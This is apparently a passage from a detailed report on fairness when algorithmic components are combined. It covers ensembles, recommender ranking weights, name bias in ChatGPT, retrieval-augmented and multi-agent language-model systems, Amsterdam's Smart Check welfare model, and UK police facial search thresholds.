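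Dwork and Ilvento solve this by shuffling the candidates before assessing them, a method they call PermuteThenClassify. Each of the four then has a 25 per cent chance. They prove that the method preserves individual fairness for any number of places if the model is fair. An employer can also use it to decide on applications as they arrive, whatever their order, if it knows in advance how many people will apply. If it does not know the number, and the order favours some people, no fair method exists.

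Outside constraints can also rule out a fair selection. Suppose a college has ten places and must give at least half to students who pay full tuition. Only five of its 30 applicants can pay, and each of them is exactly as able as a different five of the other 25. The college has to admit all five who can pay. The other 25 compete for the remaining five places, so their average chance is 20 per cent, and at least one of them must have a chance at least 80 percentage points lower than an equally able student who can pay. A rule that reserves places for a demographic group can have the same effect, which is one way group and individual fairness conflict.

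### Unfair components in a fair system

Composition can also hide or remove unfairness. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) studies systems that assign each person at random to one of several models, much as a court assigns cases to judges. In one example, the first model accepts two-thirds of women and no men, while the second accepts one-third of men and no women. A system that randomly assigns a third of people to the first model and the rest to the second accepts two-ninths of each sex, or about 22 per cent.

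Choosing at random between two unfair models can be more accurate than using a single fair model. Suppose a high score on some measure indicates a good candidate among men but a bad one among women. A single cut-off that accepts equal shares of both sexes is right only 50 per cent of the time. Now suppose a coin toss decides between two models, one that accepts only the good female candidates and one that accepts only the good male candidates. This also gives equal acceptance rates, and it is right 75 per cent of the time.

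A component-level check would reject every model in these mixtures, while a system-level test of selection rates would accept the mixtures. However, a man assigned to the women-only model has no chance of being selected, so the majority's objection in *Teal* also applies here. An owner who relies on such a mixture should at least be able to justify the random assignment to the people it excludes.

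### Steps that prepare the data

The steps that clean and transform data before it reaches the model are components too. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) examined these steps in 37 published machine learning pipelines. They removed one step at a time, retrained the model and checked whose predictions changed.

One pipeline predicted whether applicants in a German dataset were good credit risks. Without its two preparation steps, it gave women a favourable prediction 11.7 percentage points less often than men. With both steps, the gap was 0.5 points in women's favour. Biswas and Rajan attributed the change to a step that keeps only the most predictive attributes. Adding this step turned a good rating into a bad one for 3.6 per cent of men and 1.1 per cent of women, which offset the model's tendency to favour men.

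The 2.5-point difference between 3.6 and 1.1 is far short of the full 12-point change, so the effect of one step does not fully account for the effect of both. The dataset also has only 1,000 records, and Biswas and Rajan found that results on small datasets varied more between runs.

They showed that a developer can create such an offset deliberately. When one step favoured men, they looked for a later step that favoured women. But a step's effect depends on the rest of the pipeline. The same method of rescaling numbers had opposite effects on fairness in two pipelines that used different types of model. A developer who relies on an offset therefore has to retest the whole pipeline after changing any part of it.

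A step that looks unfair may also be harmless. In the pipeline that ProPublica used to analyse COMPAS, data cleaning removed proportionally more men than women, but Biswas and Rajan found that the cleaning steps had almost no effect on the fairness of the predictions.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models into one. Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, tested 168 ensembles on four public datasets. One, which used the German credit data, had a gap of 20.3 points between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. Removing two of its models cut the gap to 14.8 points, although each was fair when tested alone. A developer who removed only the least fair model would have left both in place.

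The method of combining predictions can matter as much as the models. Another ensemble used four models to predict whether people had a high income. When it averaged their probabilities, the gap between men and women was 14 points. When each model had one vote, the gap was 7. One of the four, a decision tree, gave only probabilities of 0 or 1, while the others gave values in between. If three models give a probability of 0.4 and the tree gives 1, the average is 0.55 and the prediction is "high income", even though three of the four models disagree. Averaging therefore gave the most influence to the tree, which was also the least fair of the four. Voting lowered accuracy by about two points, and in some other ensembles averaging was fairer.

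Gohar and colleagues also tested stacking, in which another model learns to combine the others' predictions. Adding a second layer of models reduced the gap in selection rates by 31.8 per cent on average but lowered accuracy by 6.5 per cent.

Even combining versions of one model can reduce fairness. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 neural networks on face photographs and chest X-rays, and averaged the predictions of ten at a time. The ten had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting points. In a task that classified people as young or old, averaging increased both accuracy and the gap between men's and women's selection rates by 2.2 points. On the main set of faces, averaging significantly changed at least one fairness measure in four of six combinations of task and group.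 The largest changes reduced fairness, but some improved it.

The cause seems to be that the networks disagree more about some groups than others. Averaging can correct a mistake that only a few of the ten networks make, but not one that they all make. A group on which the networks disagree more therefore gains more from averaging, and this was often the group that already did better. Schweighofer and colleagues could largely correct the gap, without losing the extra accuracy, by adjusting the decision rule for each group after averaging, using the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalized odds. This method works on the combined output, so nobody has to repair the ten networks.

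*FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) found, more favourably, that ensembles improve results for the worst-performing group. The two findings are compatible. If averaging raises accuracy from 80 to 81 per cent in one group and from 85 to 88 per cent in another, the worse-off group gains but the gap widens. Most of the experiments in *FAIR-Ensemble* also defined groups by the category the model had to predict, not by a protected attribute. Ensembles may help an owner who requires a minimum standard for every group, but an owner who limits the gap between groups has to test each ensemble.

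Separate biases also do not simply add up. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) told three cooperating language-model agents to favour female students. With one model, the combined effect was almost twice the sum of the separate effects, but with three of the four other models it was smaller than the sum.

### When component checks are enough

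Dwork and Ilvento conclude that a tester who doesn't understand the whole system cannot safely judge it fair or unfair from tests of its components. A tester who does understand it can sometimes rely on component tests, depending on how the components fit together.

| How the components combine | When component checks are enough |
|---|---|
| Each person goes to one component at random | The odds are the same for everyone, and every component has equal selection rates or equal true positive rates |
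| People must pass every stage | The tester measures each stage on the people who reach it, and the product of the ratios meets the pass mark |
| One approval from any component is enough | Each component is individually fair and gives every person at least a 50 per cent chance |
| One component assigns a label and others act on it | The labelling is individually fair, and later decisions depend on nothing but the label |

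Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proved the first condition and showed that it does not extend to predictive value, the share of approved people who deserved approval. Suppose one model has a predictive value of 90 per cent in each group, and another has 60 per cent in each. Out of 1,000 applicants per group, the first model would approve 300 from group A and 100 from group B, and the second would approve 100 from group A and 300 from group B. If a coin toss assigns each applicant to a model, the system approves about 200 from each group. Its predictive value is about 82.5 per cent for group A but only 67.5 per cent for group B, because most of group B's approvals come from the weaker model.

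Generous lenders are more likely to meet the 50 per cent condition than selective colleges. When single components fall short, a tester may treat several as one. If two lenders each approve a borrower with a probability of 30 per cent, the borrower has a 51 per cent chance of at least one approval, so the pair can meet the condition although neither lender does. The tester must then check that the pair is individually fair. There is no such shortcut when people need every approval. If two people have chances of 90 and 50 per cent of passing one test, their chances of passing two such tests are 81 and 25 per cent, so the gap grows from 40 to 56 points.

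The last condition would apply to the hiring product if the shortlisting model labelled each applicant "strong", "medium" or "weak" and the recruiter saw only the label. Two applicants with nearly the same chance of each label would then have nearly the same chance of a job, whatever the recruiter did with the labels. But the recruiter reads the applications, which include names, schools and gaps in employment, so checking the labels would not be enough.

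## Composition measured in recommenders and language-model assistants

The hiring product judges applicants, but many other products with several models serve the people who use them. A recommender picks jobs, videos or posts, and an assistant such as ChatGPT writes answers. Researchers have tested whether what users receive is fair when the parts of these products are fair.

### How a recommender works

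A large recommender usually works in three steps:

1. A retrieval model narrows millions of items down to the hundreds or thousands that might suit the user.
2. Several scoring models each predict something different about the remaining items, such as the chance that the user will click on a job or apply for it.
3. A ranking formula combines the predictions, usually as a weighted sum, and the items with the highest totals appear first.

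*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta, LinkedIn, Microsoft, X, Snapchat, Pinterest and Spotify among the companies that have said or suggested that they use a version of this design. It notes that fairness research and audits focus on the second step.

Suppose a job site gives clicks a weight of 1 and applications a weight of 0.5. A user has a 60 per cent chance of clicking on job X and a 10 per cent chance of applying for it, so job X's total is 0.65. For job Y the chances are 40 and 30 per cent and the total is 0.55, so the user sees job X first. If the site raises the weight on applications to 2, job Y's total becomes 1.0 and job X's becomes 0.8, so the user sees job Y first even though the scoring models are the same.

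### Google's study of separate fixes

Different teams often build the scoring models. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, a study from Google, asked whether the whole recommender becomes fair if each team makes its own model fair. They began with an invented bookshop that multiplies two predictions:

| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
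| Author | Non-white | Non-white | White | White |
| Predicted chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking the books by either prediction alone puts one book from each group in the top two places, but ranking them by the product of the two predictions puts books by white authors in both. This happens because two middling scores can have a higher product than one high and one low score.

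Wang and colleagues proved that fairness does carry over under certain conditions. For example, each group's scores can have the same median on every component and be symmetric around it, as long as the combined scores are symmetric too. (For multiplied scores, the condition applies to their logarithms.)

They tested this on artificial data with 1,000 items per group, where one group started with higher scores on both components. They measured the gap between the groups' exposure as a share of total exposure. When the two scores were independent, giving both groups the same distribution of scores on each component reduced the gap from 0.53 to nearly zero. In a second dataset, items in the disadvantaged group that scored high on one component tended to score low on the other. The same correction reduced the gap only from 0.54 to 0.25, because few of the disadvantaged group's items had a combined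 score high enough to reach the top.

A cruder correction, which rescaled each group's scores to have the same mean and spread, gave an odder result on the second dataset. It left a gap of 0.15 when applied to one component but 0.39 when applied to both.

The study's main case was a large recommender in actual use, which combined a click model with two models of user satisfaction. The test took pairs of items, one from each of two unnamed groups, where the user had clicked on only one. It measured how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. Wang and colleagues then simulated the effect of correcting each model:

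| Models corrected | Accuracy when the clicked item is from group A | Accuracy when it is from group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 74.1% | 15.5 points |
| Click model | 64.7% | 74.1% | 9.4 points |
| First satisfaction model | 66.7% | 74.1% | 7.4 points |
| Second satisfaction model | 62.0% | 74.1% | 12.1 points |
| All three | 76.3% | 74.1% | 2.2 points |

No single correction was enough, but the three together removed most of the gap. Wang and colleagues say this is because most of the scores were correlated with each other, unlike those in the second artificial dataset.

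The simulation was optimistic in one respect, because it adjusted the scores using users' recorded clicks. A simpler correction that ignored clicks left a similar gap of 2.4 points, but partly by lowering accuracy for group B from 74.1 to 65.5 per cent.

The researchers also retrained the real models with a penalty for unequal accuracy. Retraining one model left a gap of 6.7 to 8.8 points, and retraining all three left a gap of 1.3 points. They did not report each group's accuracy after retraining, so some of this improvement may also have come from serving group B less well.

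The simulation correctly predicted that all three models needed work, but it was a poor guide to which one to fix first. It ranked the first satisfaction model as the most useful to correct and the second as the least useful. Retraining reversed that order, although it used slightly different data.

### What users want: LinkedIn's framework

The Google study compared groups of items. Hsu and colleagues, most of whom worked at LinkedIn, compared groups of users and asked how much each group benefits from its recommendations. For a job recommender, the salient outcome is being hired, and clicks and applications are only early signs of it. They define a user's utility as a weighted sum of what actually happens:

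Utility = Σ α\*ₖ(g) × Yₖ,

where Yₖ is an outcome such as a click or an application, and α\*ₖ(g) is the value that users in group g place on it. The recommender has its own weights, αₖ, which are the same for everyone. If the scoring models are calibrated and the recommender's weights are proportional to a group's true preferences, that group gets the highest utility possible from the items retrieved.

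A gap can appear when two groups want different things. Suppose users in group A want interesting jobs to browse, so they get 1 unit of utility from a click and none from an application. Users in group B want jobs they could get, so they get 2 units from an application and none from a click. The predictions for jobs X and Y above are exactly right for everyone.

| Job shown to everyone | Utility in group A | Utility in group B | Average if 80% of users are in group A |
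|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Job Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

A company that tunes its weights for the highest average utility will show job X to everyone. Group B then gets a third of group A's utility, and an audit of the scoring models would find nothing wrong. Each group could get a utility of 0.6 if the site used different weights for each group, but Hsu and colleagues rule this out because it treats users differently by demographic group. The site could instead ask each user what they are looking for.

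### Dividing the gap into parts

Groups may also differ in their jobs, skills and past behaviour. To separate these differences from differences in preference, Hsu and colleagues define a shared population, which gives most weight to the kinds of user common in both groups. They then split the gap into three parts. Suppose average utility is 0.50 in group A and 0.36 in group B, but 0.46 and 0.40 among users with shared profiles:

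- 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04 comes from profiles more common in group A, such as workers in an industry for which the recommender works well.
- 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06 separates users who look the same to the recommender but belong to different groups.
- 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04 comes from profiles more common in group B, for which it works badly.

The three parts add up to the full gap of 0.14. The middle one is the closest to unfairness in the ordinary sense, and Hsu and colleagues proved that it can be no larger than the expected value of

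Σ [ |α\*ₖ(A) − α\*ₖ(B)| × |Yₖ − fₖ| + |αₖ − α\*ₖ(A)| × fₖ + |αₖ − α\*ₖ(B)| × fₖ ],

where fₖ is the scoring model's prediction. Better predictions shrink only the first term. The other two depend on how far the shared weights are from what each group wants, and while the groups disagree, no shared weights can make both terms zero. This is an upper limit, so it does not prove that a gap exists, but the example of jobs X and Y shows how one can arise.

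A second bound concerns retrieval and assumes that the scoring models are calibrated and the weights match users' preferences. If the best retrieved item is worse by ε for users with shared profiles than for group A as a whole, the resulting utility gap is at least ε times the smallest preference weight. If ε is 0.3 and the smallest weight is 0.5, the gap would be at least 0.15.

The proof of this bound is flawed because it subtracts one upper limit on utility from another as if they were the utilities themselves. The bound holds if users value every outcome equally and predictions are perfect, but it can fail otherwise. Retrieval quality counts a click and an application equally, so a group whose members care about applications could get better retrieval by this measure, mostly in clicks, and still be worse off. The practical warning does not depend on the proof, because the later steps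 cannot recommend a job that retrieval has dropped, and companies often tune retrieval for speed and for a single outcome such as clicks.

### Searching for fairer weights

Hsu and colleagues propose choosing the weights for both average utility and equality. For k groups, they measure equality as

1 − k/(k − 1) × Σ (group's share of total utility − 1/k)²,

where total utility is the sum of the groups' averages. The result is 1 when all groups have the same average. Job X scores 0.75 and job Y scores 0.96, so job X is better on average utility and job Y on equality. The measure would not change if everyone's utility fell by half, which is one reason to consider the average as well.

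A company cannot calculate in advance how users will respond to new weights, so it has to try some. The method, a form of Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next weights to try. The aim is to find weights that improve on the best combinations of utility and equality already found.

The researchers tested this on film, clothing and electronics data and on one artificial dataset. Their scoring models were about equally accurate for both groups. On the film data, for example, the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one was 0.78 in one group and 0.79 in the other for the first outcome, and 0.93 in both for the second. They put 80 per cent of users in one group and gave the groups different preferences. They ran 20 trials of 20 rounds each, comparing their method with random weights and with a search based only on average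 utility.

The joint search produced significantly more equal results than both alternatives on all four datasets, though on the electronics data its average utility was slightly below that of random weights. The researchers invented the differences in preference between groups, so the experiments show that the method can help if groups want different things, but not that LinkedIn's users differ in this way. To use the method, a company must also know which groups enough of its users belong to, so that it can measure equality in each round.

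### The parts of an assistant

An assistant also has several components around its main model. A developer may test the model on a benchmark such as BBQ, which asks questions about people from different social groups. Many BBQ questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown" and a stereotyped guess is wrong. If the tester sends these questions straight to the model, the result does not cover the rest of the product. The effects in this table are invented examples:

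| Component | What it does | How it could change a group's outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model how to behave in this product | "Suggest jobs near the user's home" gives fewer options to a group that lives far from employers |
| Memory | Stores facts about the user for later chats | The user's name leads to different career advice |
| Retrieved documents | Add passages from a database or the web to the question | Old recruitment guides describe engineers as men |
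| Filters | Block some requests or answers | A filter that treats "gay" as a sexual term blocks harmless health questions |

A tester can find out which component matters by switching it on and off while asking the same questions.

### OpenAI's test of names in ChatGPT

OpenAI researchers made such a comparison for memory in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats. The name could come from ChatGPT's memory or from Custom Instructions, a profile filled in by the user.

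The researchers sorted 1.1 million English opening messages from paying users into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a CV. They had six models answer the same message for users with typically female and typically male names. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of answers without being shown which name went with which answer. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

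Answers also vary by chance. Suppose a model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter it will be the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

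In randomly chosen chats, every model had a net rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1 per cent. The rate was highest in story writing, where it exceeded 2 per cent for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality by sex or race.

When ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o mini, harmful stereotypes were about 2.15 times as common across tasks when the user's name came from memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's instructions to the model describe the Custom Instructions profile as irrelevant to 99 per cent of requests and limit its use to those directly related to it. A benchmark run without either feature could not have detected this difference.

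Training mattered even more. Across the four models and the tasks compared, stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

The results are less certain for race than for sex. GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with people's (0.86), but the correlation was weak for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34). The test used only the first message of each chat. Like any matched-pair test, it also varied only one thing, the name, so it could not detect worse answers to people who write differently. Eloundou and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-4 was less accurate for users with limited English.

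### Retrieved documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the user's question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the model unchanged, but the survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that bias can enter both when the system finds documents and when the model writes its answer.

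Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, tested whether retrieval could undo a model's fairness training. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models on three tasks: predicting students' reading scores, answering BBQ questions and continuing conversations. For each task they built six document collections, with the share of unfair examples ranging from none to all. The system added the five most relevant passages to each question.

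A collection with 20 per cent unfair examples was enough to produce biased answers, and fairness generally declined further as that share rose. Removing unfair examples about one group did not always protect that group. For instance, GPT-4o's answers about race became less fair when the collection contained biased examples about nationality.

Fairness sometimes declined even when every example was fair. Hu and colleagues suggest that retrieved passages made the models more confident, so they guessed more often instead of choosing "unknown". The choice of fair BBQ examples may have contributed, because they came from questions with enough information for a definite answer and could have encouraged the model to give definite answers to questions that lacked it. The collections also came from the same datasets as the test questions, so a company's own documents may have weaker effects.

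Some models looked fair because they performed badly. The Llama models had lower bias scores than the GPT models on BBQ, but they answered fewer than half the questions correctly, and the smaller one refused 10 per cent of questions even without retrieval. The scoring counted refusals as unbiased. An acceptance test should therefore require a minimum rate of useful answers for every group, so that an assistant can't pass by refusing to help.

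Summarising the retrieved passages before passing them to the model reduced toxic answers more than the other changes tested, such as reordering the passages. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) also found that retrieval often worsens unfairness in small models (about 8 billion parameters or fewer). One of the two remedies it proposes is a filter that removes biased passages after retrieval.

### Several agents working together

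In a multi-agent system, several language models, called agents, work on the same task and read each other's answers. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, built 20 such systems, each with three different models. Twelve predicted whether people had a high income, and eight predicted whether bank customers were a credit risk. The agents discussed each case for up to five rounds, usually until they all agreed.

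The researchers compared accuracy for men and women. Three of the income systems gave these gaps, in percentage points:

| Models | Gap for each model alone | After open discussion | After separate drafts, then discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

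The first system had a larger gap than any of its models, and the second had a smaller one. Across all comparisons between a system and one of its models, the gap fell by a median of 3 per cent in the income task and 8 per cent in the credit task. But in the worst twentieth of comparisons, it grew by at least 38 per cent in the income task and 45 per cent in the credit task.

Madigan and colleagues conclude that tests of the separate models cannot predict a system's bias. But some of the unpredictability may be due to chance. The income test used 488 people, so fewer than ten changed predictions could account for the two-point increase in the first system. Percentage changes can also exaggerate small differences, since a gap that grows from 0.2 to 2 points has grown tenfold.

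How agents communicate can matter as well. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, gave BBQ questions to one agent or to four, all using GPT-4.1 mini. In some runs, the agents took on the identities of the social groups in the question. The table shows how often a conversation ended with no agent giving a stereotyped answer:

| | Agents with the groups' identities | Agents without identities |
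|---|---|---|
| One agent | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, cooperating | 84.3% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, debating | 77.6% | 92.8% |
| Four agents, competing | 26.7% | 86.5% |

This measure penalizes larger teams because one stereotyped answer out of four counts as a failure. If four agents answered independently and each succeeded 86.4 per cent of the time, all four would succeed in only about 56 per cent of conversations. The cooperating and debating agents did better than that, so talking to each other may have helped. Competition between agents with group identities was clearly harmful. If a product takes a majority vote among agents, its developers should test the result of the vote, since one agent's stereotype may never reach the user.

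Wu and colleagues also tested a safeguard in the experiment where some agents had instructions to favour one sex. The agents predicted which of 395 students would fail mathematics. The researchers added a conventional statistical model to the system. If its prediction agreed with the language model's, the system used that prediction, and if not, another agent decided.

The study measured bias by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. When only the predicting agent had instructions to favour female students, the safeguard cut this bias by an average of 74 per cent across five models. With Gemini 3, it fell from 47.6 points to 7.7. But when every agent had the biased instructions, including the judge, the bias with Gemini 3 was 36.6 points despite the safeguard. The two predictions disagreed more often, so the biased judge made more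 of the decisions. A company could accidentally create the same problem by giving all its agents the same badly written instructions.

### System cards

AI developers publish some of their safety and fairness results in system cards, which usually accompany a new model. According to Eloundou and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o included tests of whether the model made unfounded inferences or attributed sensitive traits to people, and of how accurately it recognised speech across demographic groups. These tests mainly concern the model, so they would not reveal a bias introduced by memory or a customer's documents. As a result of the name study, OpenAI also added internal evaluations that come closer to testing the product.

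Anyone relying on a newer card should check whether the testers used the released product, with its memory, instructions and filters on, or sent questions directly to the model. An employer that connects the assistant to its recruitment documents still needs its own test.

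## Passing the test and failing in use

An acceptance test measures a system on particular people, at a particular operating threshold and with particular staff. If any of these differs in use, a system that passed may treat groups unequally. Amsterdam's welfare office and the British police have both had well-documented cases of this problem.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When people apply for welfare in Amsterdam, staff look for mistakes in their applications and pass doubtful cases to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers.

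*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, draws on the city's code and internal documents, and on results that the city calculated at the journalists' request. Amsterdam had gone much further in checking for bias than Rotterdam or France's social security agency, whose similar systems the newsroom had already examined. Rotterdam told the newsroom that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French agency had never audited its model for bias.

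Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The facts did not include sex or ethnic background, but the designers knew that some could be related to those traits, so they compared the model's mistakes across groups.

### Which mistakes to equalise

The first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants point in different directions, depending on the measure:

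| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged, out of everybody | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged, out of everybody | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because an unfounded investigation can be stressful or even traumatic, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. Dutch applicants were worse off by the false discovery rate, but the city rejected that measure as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

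As in the Dutch student grant audit, testers can calculate the false positive share without knowing how many of the people not flagged were innocent. However, it can understate the disadvantage of innocent people in one group, because

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that needed no investigation.

The city measured the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged for investigation. This share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of applicants who needed no investigation: 25.86% × 53.0% = 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 43.88% × 40.3% = 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants. On this measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants. But among applicants who needed no investigation, it flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.7 times as often. If the city had brought both shares to 13.7%, the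 false positive rates would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants.

The same figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones did need an investigation, whereas the city's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. The city had trained the model on past investigations, and more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy".

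### Reweighting and a successful retest

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

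Overall, this was worse than the existing process. The caseworkers had different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

The city tried to correct the bias by nationality and left other gaps alone. It used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the training data contains 100 people with a Western nationality, 50 of whom needed an investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. A model can learn from this to treat anything associated with a non-Western nationality as suspicious. A standard version of the method would assign these weights:

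| | Needed an investigation | Did not need one |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 50 people × 1.10 = 55 | 50 people × 0.90 = 45 |
| Non-Western nationality | 60 people × 0.92 = 55 | 40 people × 1.125 = 45 |

In the weighted data, 55 per cent of each group needed an investigation, so nationality no longer predicts anything.

When the city retested the reweighted model, its false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same, and by this measure it looked considerably fairer than the caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown, and so had the gap between full-time parents, who were already at a disadvantage, and other applicants.

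The retest may also have been less reliable than the original test. Experts had reinvestigated only the applications that the first model flagged. The reweighted model presumably flagged some others, and nobody would have checked those as thoroughly.

### The pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all new applications, and the people it flagged faced real investigations. In most comparisons, the bias was the reverse of that in the first test. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

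The pilot also missed the city's other aims. The number of investigations rose, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project. Since the model had failed on efficiency as well as fairness, the decision does not show whether the city would have shelved a model that saved work but treated women worse.

### Possible causes of the reversal

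The results show that the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the operating threshold was too low, which would make sense for a model trained on data in which more than half of the cases were positive. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. But the threshold does not readily explain why the bias changed direction. The cause of that change remains unknown, though there are at least four possibilities.

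The applicants may have changed since the test. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30 per cent of applicants who have recently moved house and 10 per cent of the rest. If half of the Dutch applicants and half of the non-Dutch applicants in the test sample have moved, the model wrongly flags 20 per cent of each group and passes the test. If 70 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in a later sample have moved, it wrongly flags 24 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 18 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants.

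The reweighting may have overcorrected on new applicants, because the city chose the weights to fit its old data. This would fit the reversal by nationality, but it would not directly explain the gap between women and men.

The investigators may have judged cases differently in the pilot than in the earlier test. Their decisions determine whether a flag counts as wrong, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. Those decisions affected applicants only in the pilot, which could have made the investigators more careful or more suspicious.

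Part of the gap could also be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of men and 18.3 per cent of women, for example, the city would have needed data on about 1,000 men and 1,000 women to rule out equal rates.

The pilot's design made it harder to choose between these explanations. The model had completely replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the model's results with caseworkers' results on similar applications. The city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers. If both halves had shown the same new gap, the applicants or the investigators would have been a more likely cause than the model.

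Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so all the published figures depend on its own calculations. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely agree with the city's internal reports.

### Facial search in the Police National Database

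UK police use facial search to identify people in images from security cameras, phones and doorbells. An officer submits an image, called a probe, and software from the German company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. It returns a list of the most similar faces, which can be limited to those scoring above a threshold. A trained operator looks at the list and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

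The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers photographed 401 volunteers, most from acting and extras agencies and the rest from the police cadets. They searched for these people among about 180,000 reference images, nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers of women and men from each of three ethnic groups. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

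The laboratory counted the system as equitable in any of three situations:

- Performance does not vary between groups, for example because there are no false positives at the chosen threshold.
- Performance varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
- The variation has no real consequence for the people concerned when the police use the system.

The condition about significance is weak because a small test can miss a real difference. At a threshold of 0.85, for instance, the false positive rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white women. The laboratory considered the variation at this threshold too small to be statistically significant, but only 60 of the volunteers were Black women.

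Whether the system meets the condition about consequences depends on what officers do with a false match. The laboratory tested only the software, not officers' judgement.

### How the threshold changes the result

In this table, "correct person found" refers to searches for people in the database. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned someone.

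| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

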